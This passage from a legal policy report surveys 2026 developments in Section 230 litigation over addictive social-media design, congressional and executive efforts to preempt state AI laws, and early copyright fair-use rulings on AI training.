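Endless scrolling is a harder case, since the only things to scroll through in a feed are other people's posts. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to take up the question, compares Meta's feeds to a newspaper. It argues that an editor is publishing when deciding which stories to print, how many, how prominently and in what order. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, a critique of a ruling against Meta in Massachusetts, makes the same comparison.

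The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that argument on April 10, 2026, in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It held that Section 230 bars a claim only if the claim concerns publishing and blames the content the service published. For example, a claim that autoplay and notifications kept a child awake watching harmless videos does not blame the content, so Section 230 would not bar it. The court took its test from a 2022 decision by the federal appeals court that had decided *Zeran*.

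Two weeks later the Nevada Supreme Court (2026) let the state's claims against Meta proceed, following its 2025 ruling on TikTok. But Nevada also alleges that Meta's features expose children to harmful material, which is much closer to blaming the harm on the posts. To avoid Section 230, plaintiffs have to show that the feature alone caused harm, which may be difficult when a jury hears mostly about what the child saw.

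The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware narrowed Section 230 on different grounds in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about how to compile other people's posts. The appeals court reasoned that if those choices are the platform's own speech, they are not information from "another" party, and Section 230 doesn't cover them.

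Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, calls the *Anderson* reasoning misguided because a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts does not make those posts the platform's own words, and *Moody* did not address Section 230. The objection has force, since a newspaper's choice of which readers' letters to print is also protected speech, even though the newspaper did not write them. The *Anderson* reasoning would also remove protection from nearly every large platform, since all of them recommend posts. The Massachusetts test is more modest and would leave most libel claims blocked.

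Meta counts eight courts on its side of the disagreement and four on the other, but the courts do not divide that neatly. Meta lists the Ninth Circuit among its eight, though that court allowed the Snapchat suit. It lists the court that decided *Zeran* among the four against it, though that court ruled for Meta in 2025 in a case about a gunman's radicalisation on Facebook.

### Verdicts, a lost appeal and a settlement

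The first jury verdicts came in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a youth mental health fund.

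Six million dollars is trivial for either company, but about 3,300 similar cases are pending together in California's state courts. If each ended in the same award, the total would be nearly $20 billion. Many will be weaker than the first. Meta has also asked the trial judge to void that verdict under Section 230. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported in June that Meta argues the woman was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms.

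Another large group of suits is in federal court in Oakland, California. KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* reports more than 3,000 suits, while Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026) gives about 2,400. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled on the platforms' features one at a time, allowing claims over weak parental controls and dismissing claims over recommendation algorithms. Meta and TikTok appealed before any trial.

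On August 10 the Ninth Circuit (2026) dismissed their appeals as premature. A party can usually appeal only when a case is over. Immunities that protect people from being sued at all, such as the one for government officials, are an exception because a trial would destroy the protection. The court held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, so the companies had to go through their trials first. It did not decide whether the law covers addictive design.

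This ruling on procedure may matter as much as any of the rulings on scope. The digital-rights group EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the law's text and purpose. The ruling weakens the feature that Keller valued most, the ability to end a case early. A trial judge can still dismiss a claim at the start. But if the judge wrongly refuses, the company must pay for years of litigation, and let a jury read its internal emails, before a higher court will correct the error.

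Sixteen days later, in the second week of the first federal trial, Meta agreed to settle with the states. The company would pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Users under 18 would get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. An independent auditor would have the right to report to the attorneys general, according to Ruwitch's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The deal needed Gonzalez Rogers's approval.

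If the agreement takes effect, state officials and a single company, Meta, will have written more detailed rules for teenagers' social media than Congress has in thirty years. The terms also give Meta a reason to want its competitors regulated, because teenagers could move to TikTok when Meta's platforms have to shut off at midnight.

The latest reported step differs from case to case:

| Case | Effect on Section 230 | Latest reported step |
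|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | Recommendations are the platform's own speech | The 2024 ruling sent the case back to the trial court and binds federal courts in that region |
| *Doe v. Meta* | Promoting posts counts as publishing, by precedent | The plaintiffs sought a rehearing, which Meta opposed in June 2026 |
| Los Angeles verdict | A design claim reached a jury and won | Meta asked the judge in June 2026 to void it |
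| Massachusetts v. Meta | Design claims allowed | Meta petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2026, and the state agreed to settle |
| Nevada v. Meta | Design claims allowed | Meta petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2026, and the state joined the settlement |
| Federal suits in Oakland | No ruling on scope | The states agreed to settle, and the first school-district trials are due in February 2027 |

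Meta's settlement could deprive the Supreme Court of its best opportunity yet to rule on how Section 230 applies to addictive algorithms. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported Meta's petition in the Massachusetts case on August 21, five days before the deal. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta* says the agreement is meant to end the state's case, and 2 News lists Nevada's share at up to $256 million. The Court does not decide disputes that the parties have resolved. If the petitions are withdrawn or dismissed, the Massachusetts and Nevada rulings will most likely remain binding in those states, but other courts will be free to disagree, so there will be no single national rule.

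Section 230's central sentence has not changed since 1996, but its effect now depends on where a plaintiff sues and what the complaint is about. It took 25 years for courts to begin narrowing the immunity in earnest, and they have done so for claims about product design, which few people had in mind in 1996. Few courts have narrowed it for libel.

### Would AI law go the same way?

Critics of the technology industry often present Section 230 as a warning about AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the March hearing that the law had let companies "escape accountability" and that Congress should not repeat the mistake. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, has drawn the same lesson in opposing a federal law that would displace state AI rules. The comparison is useful, but the two cases differ in what happens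 when Congress does nothing.

With Section 230, Congress deliberately granted immunity from a class of lawsuits that ordinary law allowed, and every later deadlock has kept that immunity in place. No federal statute gives AI developers a comparable shield. The ordinary law of negligence and defective products applies to them unless a legislature says otherwise, although courts have yet to settle whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. A deadlock in Congress therefore mostly preserves AI companies' exposure to lawsuits. Carson's warning fits a bill that would create a shield much better than it fits current law.

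Section 230 also protects speech, so librarians, reviewers and civil-liberties groups with no stake in the industry's profits have defended it. The Constitution would still protect much of the same material if Congress repealed the law. A law protecting a company from liability after its AI agent emptied a customer's bank account would have fewer such defenders. But AI companies would probably invoke the First Amendment against rules about what a chatbot may say, as Meta has done for its feeds.

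The politics of the two laws also started differently. Hardly anyone had reason to oppose Cox and Wyden's clause in 1995, and the people it would later prevent from suing, such as Kenneth Zeran, a private individual who received abusive phone calls, did not yet know they would want to. AI companies already have rich and organised opponents, who would fight a broad immunity before it passed and could choose strong cases to bring first, which matters when early rulings determine what later judges ask.

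But organised opposition also makes a statute harder to correct once it is in force. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, worried at the hearing that a law passed now would not cover the superintelligent AI that people were already telling her about. Section 230's history justifies the worry, because Congress took 22 years to narrow the immunity once, for one crime, and the Supreme Court never interpreted it in the thirty years before Meta's petitions. Companies that want similar immunity for AI would still have to get it through Congress, but they could then rely on the same delays.

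## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. Such a law could last as long as an immunity like Section 230, which Congress has not given AI companies. None of the proposals had passed by early December 2026. They differ in how much state law they would override and how hard they would be to undo.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Under Article VI of the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can say explicitly in a statute that it overrides state law, which lawyers call express preemption. Lawsuits then concern which state laws the statute's wording covers.

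Courts can also infer that federal law overrides state law. In field preemption, they find that federal regulation of a subject is so complete that states may not add any rules, even ones that agree with it. The Supreme Court treated the safety of nuclear power plants this way in 1983, though it let California halt new plants for economic reasons. In conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state rule because nobody could obey both, or because the state rule obstructs what the federal law is meant to achieve.

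It is hard to prove that nobody could obey both a state law and a federal one. Federal rules once let Florida growers pick avocados by calendar date, while California barred avocados with less than 8% oil. In 1963 the Supreme Court found no conflict, since growers could leave the fruit on the tree until it met both standards. It can be easier to show that state law obstructs a federal policy. In 2000 the Court blocked a lawsuit over a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

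Congress has passed no general AI statute that could occupy the field or conflict with much state law, so a broad override would need new, express wording. That wording can set a floor, as the federal minimum wage does by letting states require higher pay. It can also set a ceiling, as the 1978 airline deregulation law did by forbidding states to regulate fares, routes and services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the ban also stopped states from policing misleading fare advertisements.

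### A ceiling with no rule beneath it

A federal ceiling removes state rules without creating federal ones. If Congress forbids states to require safety tests for AI models and doesn't require such tests itself, developers don't have to run them.

Something like this happened with health insurance. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Congress wrote it mainly to protect pensions and included few rules for health plans. At the time, employers rarely hired outside companies to decide in advance which treatments a plan would cover.

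In the late 1980s, Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her in hospital for a high-risk pregnancy, but the company reviewing claims for her employer's health plan approved only ten hours a day of home nursing. The fetus died while no nurse was on duty. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that ERISA, the federal law governing employee benefit plans, barred the family's claim under state law, and acknowledged that federal law gave them no remedy either. Both houses of Congress passed bills in 2001 to let such patients sue, but they never agreed on a common text.

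### The ten-year moratorium

The first major attempt to override state AI laws would have left the same kind of gap, because it set no federal safety standards. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. It exempted laws that applied to everyone and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

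Republicans used a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster, so the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Every provision in such a bill must affect the budget, so Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

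The opposition was weaker than that count suggests. Cruz also voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, and he has kept working for preemption. If the clause had survived, repealing it would have been harder than passing it, because an ordinary repeal bill would have faced a filibuster. Opponents could have avoided the filibuster by using the same budget procedure, but only if their repeal also affected the budget.

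### What an executive order can do

Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to list the most onerous laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

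The order could not cancel a state law by itself, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress. In 2005 President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling and reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with the state because no statute or treaty gave the president that authority.

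The task force also needs a legal ground for its lawsuits. The order suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A state law that favoured local companies would be easier to challenge.

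A national AI disclosure standard from the FCC would probably also fail to override state laws, unless Congress has given the agency power over AI developers. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, it also tried to bar states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in 2019 because the agency had given up the regulatory power that might have supported it.

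The order may still influence states that want the broadband money or want to avoid a lawsuit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. It is right about the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law using power that Congress has delegated to it.

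In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for the authority it lacked to override state AI laws. Its legislative framework would replace state laws that impose "undue burdens" with a light national standard. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI.

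### The June draft

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but this time he offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. The largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire federally licensed auditors.

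The official summary, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), says the bill would override state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The bill text, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), instead refers to laws "specifically regulating" development. A court could take "targeting" to refer to a law's purpose and "regulating" to its effect.

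The legal scholar Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at a state law's effect when deciding whether federal law preempts it. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same logic, a state law on how chatbots treat children might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

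Bullock thinks the draft would also override a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct. The draft contains no equivalent federal ban. Its audits cover catastrophic risks from the largest developers, but its override of state law covers the development of any AI model, so some of that development would have no AI-specific rules.

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, and deployment as making the model "available for use". If a company used a powerful model only for its own research, a court might decide that the company had not deployed it, in which case states could not regulate that use specifically.

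The override and the federal audit rules would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so each side would lose something if Congress did nothing. But the two expiry clauses are separate, and a later Congress could renew the override while letting the audit rules lapse. Three years is also a long time in AI. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, the price of a given ability would fall about 2,200-fold before the states regained their power.

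Reactions to the draft did not follow party lines. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements for companies. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broad override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

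### A narrower override with no expiry date

Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as legislative text for one part of the draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would override state laws only where they require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of that work, or report safety incidents. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws.

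The bill is much closer to a one-for-one trade because it creates federal duties in the same three areas. It also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. Federal officials, including the president, could not restrict a model on that ground in any other way.

But the new preemption section has no expiry date. It also applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (1 followed by 26 zeros). A state probably could not require a smaller developer to report the theft of its model, even though the bill would not require this either. It is less clear whether states could impose some other duties on smaller developers, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference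 to the large models.

The gap could grow because officials could raise the calculation threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If the threshold became too lax, only Congress could tighten it.

The override also covers only state laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The bill does not specify whether "new" means created after the act or additional to the federal duties. Under the first reading, the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois might survive. Companies and states would probably litigate the meaning for years.

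The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September.

### The Senate draft and the midterms

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a bill with stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the main negotiators were Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

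A duty of care could stay useful longer than a list of required documents, because courts can consider what a careful developer would do with the technology available at the time. But if the Senate bill applied that duty only to catastrophic risks while preempting every state AI law, it would leave a larger regulatory gap than the FRONTIER Act would.

The FRONTIER Act and other pending bills will lapse if they do not pass before the newly elected Democratic majorities take over in January 2027. House plans that emerged in November would make federal law a minimum standard and keep stricter state laws in force.

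Because of the election, a bill that mainly removes state laws now needs the support of Democratic leaders to reach a vote. A bill that sets strict federal duties and leaves the states free to add more needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Each side could block the other's preferred version until at least January 2029, and the state laws will stay in place unless the two sides agree. They might still trade narrow preemption of state laws for strong federal duties, as Obernolte and Trahan tried to do, and the administration has become more interested in controlling advanced models since the spring.

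The proposals with a stated design compare as follows:

| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | What would replace them | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Ten years | No federal standard | A new statute, or a ten-year wait |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but some face lawsuits and funding pressure | Until a president revokes it | Nothing by itself | A president's signature |
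| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens" | Left to Congress | A light national standard | A new statute, if Congress enacts it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years unless renewed | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed audits | A new statute, or a three-year wait |
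| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No expiry date for the override | Federal duties in the same areas, and emergency orders | A new statute |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | Unpublished | A duty of care and a power to block models | A new statute |

The November House plans would be the easiest to correct. If a federal floor turned out to be too low, any state could require more without waiting for Congress. Congress would still have to change a floor that was too strict, because no state can relax a federal rule.

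### The three-year moratorium that became permanent

An expiry date on federal preemption helps the states only if Congress lets the preemption expire. The closest precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, sponsored by Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who had also written Section 230. Some states had begun to tax internet access, and Congress worried that many local authorities would tax the same online sale.

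In October 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years. It also banned taxes that charged the same online sale twice or treated online sales worse than ordinary ones. States that already taxed access could continue. A 19-member commission was supposed to find a lasting solution in the meantime, but it reported in April 2000 without the two-thirds majority that the law required for formal recommendations.

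The ban expired in October 2001, and Congress restored it five weeks later for about two years. It expired again in November 2003. This time several senators held up the renewal, including Lamar Alexander, a former governor of Tennessee. Telephone calls were moving to the internet, and a broad ban on taxing internet access could have cost states much of their telephone tax revenue. After thirteen months Congress renewed the ban until 2007, with an exception that let states tax internet calls.

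The next extension, which the House approved 402–0 in 2007, lasted seven years. Congress then extended the ban for short periods in a series of spending bills. In February 2016, more than seventeen years after the ban began as a three-year measure, Congress made it permanent in a customs enforcement bill that the Senate passed 75–20. The seven states that still taxed internet access had to stop by mid-2020.

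The deadlines did have some value because they forced Congress to reconsider the ban. Alexander and his allies used one to win the exception for telephone calls. Other senators tried to get a law letting states collect sales tax from distant online sellers in return for making the ban permanent. They gave up that leverage in 2016 for the promise of a vote, which never took place. States gained the power to collect the tax only in 2018, when the Supreme Court decided *Wayfair*.

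The tax ban is a poor example of a frozen rule, because most of Congress wanted to keep it and hardly any voters wanted a new tax on their internet bills. An override of state AI laws might be harder to renew, since child-safety groups and state officials would campaign against it, and it would lapse if Congress deadlocked. But its supporters could attach a renewal to a spending bill that Congress had to pass, as supporters of the tax ban did.

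Other temporary overrides have ended in different ways. In 1996 Congress overrode several kinds of state credit-reporting law until January 2004. A month before the deadline it made the override permanent, but gave consumers new rights in return, including a free credit report every year. In 1980 Congress overrode state interest caps on business and farm loans for three years. That override lapsed on schedule, after falling interest rates had eased the problem behind it. Companies, by contrast, will probably complain about differing state AI laws for as long as states pass them.

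### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state, so the strictest large state can set the terms for the whole country. People elsewhere then live under rules made by legislators they did not elect. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an opinion article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored both of their bills, contrasts uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

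The patchwork of state laws on the safety of the most capable models is so far mostly a worry about the future. According to Bullock, the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The complaint is stronger for a small company selling hiring software, which has few lawyers and may have to follow many states' definitions.

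Federal agencies also have more expertise than state ones. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers, but its law doesn't explicitly let officials write detailed rules for auditors. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. Federal licensing of auditors could prevent that, but the necessary expertise takes years to build, which is a reason to start before a crisis.

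States can also adopt bad rules that are hard to change. If California's voters passed an AI ban as hard to amend as Proposition 22, the ballot measure on ride-hailing drivers, and companies withdrew products nationwide because they could not abandon the California market, an act of Congress might be the quickest remedy. This is a real argument for preemption, but Congress could override that particular rule rather than bar every state in advance from regulating AI.

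### The case for leaving states free

Opponents of preemption can point out that Congress took some of its ideas from state laws. The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium in July 2025. California passed its frontier AI law that September, New York's governor signed one in December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied California's law almost word for word. If the moratorium had passed, states would have had little reason to write these laws, and Congress would have had no working example to copy.

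OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a "reverse federalism" also borrows from the states. It would put recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. This weakens the fear that states will rush into extreme rules, but it also suggests that the state laws may be too weak for more capable systems, in which case states will need to revise them.

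A federal ceiling would prevent those revisions. If the 180-day line for stored email had been a ceiling, for example, California could not have passed its own warrant rule for older messages. Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* similarly say the June draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling. Bullock worries most about blocking the state laws that would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. In that account, a federal framework adequate for 2026 could stay in place after AI has advanced beyond what it covers, because Congress has found it much harder than states to pass AI laws.

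States sometimes regulate badly, and a company may follow one state's mistake nationwide. But at any given time, at least one of the fifty legislatures can probably change its law, which gives the others evidence of the effects. A single federal rule allows no such comparison within the country.

Car emissions law offers a compromise. In 1967 Congress overrode state standards for new cars but let California seek federal permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's rules, so carmakers face two sets of standards instead of fifty. An AI law could give a few states a similar role. But the arrangement depends on federal consent. In 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled the permission for California's plan to phase out new petrol cars, and California sued to restore it.

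## Early copyright rulings on AI training and AI output

States can't correct a bad copyright rule, because the federal Copyright Act of 1976 displaced nearly all state copyright law. Whether a company may copy books, articles and songs to train an AI system therefore depends on that act and on how federal judges interpret it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists 97 American copyright lawsuits against AI companies as of March 2026.

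### The four fair use factors

Training normally starts with copying whole works onto the developer's computers. That infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and nearly every AI company relies on fair use. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original.
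- **Nature of the work.** Novels get more protection than factual writing.
- **Amount taken.** Judges compare how much the user copied with how much the purpose required.
- **Market effect.** Judges consider harm to the potential market for the work or to its value.

The Act does not assign weights to the factors. A judge applies them to the evidence in one lawsuit, so another judge with better evidence can reach the opposite result about the same technology. Trial rulings do not bind other courts, and a judge may abandon an earlier ruling in the same case, as happened in the first AI training case to reach a decision.

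### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from headnotes, which are short summaries that editors attach to court opinions on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Ross's system returned passages from the opinions, which nobody owns, and did not generate text.

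Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left fair use to a jury in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2023). In February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use. He found that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters and that the other two fair-use factors favoured Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*.

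He then let Ross appeal before any trial. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed his ruling. This was the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

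Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, but the court treated training as an intermediate step and looked at the finished product, which helped lawyers find relevant law, just as Westlaw did. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's answer to the argument that copying had been convenient: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free judicial opinions.

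Both sides of the wider dispute have read a lot into this decision. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the rights holders' view, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The holding is narrow, since the court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, but other courts could adopt its method of looking past training to what the product is for. That purpose was easy to identify for Ross, which made one product for one market. It is much harder to identify for a general model that writes code, drafts letters and summarises the news.

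### Two judges in San Francisco

In June 2025, one federal court issued two rulings on generative AI within two days. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books used to train the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was highly transformative and fair use, and that scanning purchased books was also fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) emphasises his ruling that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, which left the piracy to be tried. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Alsup did not decide whether such output would infringe.

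In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models, which Meta had also trained on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but wrote that in many circumstances such training would be illegal. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of the market harm he considered most important. The case was not a class action, so the ruling covers only those thirteen authors. It left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

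The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup saw building the library as a separate use that needed its own justification, while Chhabria saw the downloads as part of the training, so the training's transformative purpose counted in their favour. A developer holding the same files might owe billions of dollars under Alsup's approach and nothing under Chhabria's.

### When AI output floods a market

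The sharpest disagreement was about AI output that competes with human work without copying it. Suppose a novelist sells 10,000 books a year. Then AI-written novels that copy none of the novelist's sentences or plots appear in the same genre, and the novelist's sales fall to 7,000. Alsup would not count the 3,000 lost sales, because he thought copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books.

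Chhabria would count competing works generated by AI as market harm. He called this harm market dilution and expected it to decide many cases. He rejected the comparison between training AI and teaching schoolchildren to write, because a class of children can't produce endless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He expected little harm to famous novelists and more to writers of typical romances or to unknown authors trying to find readers.

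The text of the Act gives Chhabria some support, because it refers to the effect of "the use" on the market and does not require the competing product to be a copy. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report. But he has little support from precedent, since courts had almost always looked for a substitute that took something from the original. A rule against dilution could also be hard to limit, because spell-checkers, cheap printing and writing courses have all increased the supply of competing books.

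This dispute will matter more as AI improves. Alsup's reasoning applies equally to a model that writes bad novels and one that writes better novels than any human. Chhabria's reasoning makes training harder to defend as the output gets better and cheaper, so a method that was lawful for a weak model could be unlawful for its successor.

### The position in December 2026

The next major ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined suits of The New York Times, other publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies have asked him to rule for them without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that no decision had come by early November. In September the Justice Department told Stein that training should not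 expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*).

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position that may prove influential. According to Rijo, it told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. The second practice looks more like the direct competition that led the court to rule against Ross.

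| Case | Was the training fair use? | Does competing output count as harm? | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | No | The question did not arise, because the system wrote nothing | The Third Circuit affirmed in September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes, but keeping a pirated library was not | No | The parties settled, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026 |
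| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Yes, on the evidence presented | Yes, and it could be decisive | A trial is due on other issues, according to Contreras (2026) |
| OpenAI litigation in New York | Undecided | Undecided | The judge has both sides' arguments |

By early 2026, a rough consensus had formed that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) observes. But only trial judges have reached this consensus, and no appeals court has yet applied fair use to the training of a generative model, so a single appellate ruling could still overturn it. Early Section 230 law settled faster because other courts soon followed *Zeran*.

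### What $1.5 billion bought

Anthropic had good reason to settle *Bartz* before the piracy trial. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 works in the settlement. The authors had reason to settle too, because a loss at trial or on appeal could have left them with nothing.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works. The authors' lawyers, who first asked for $300 million, received about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026).

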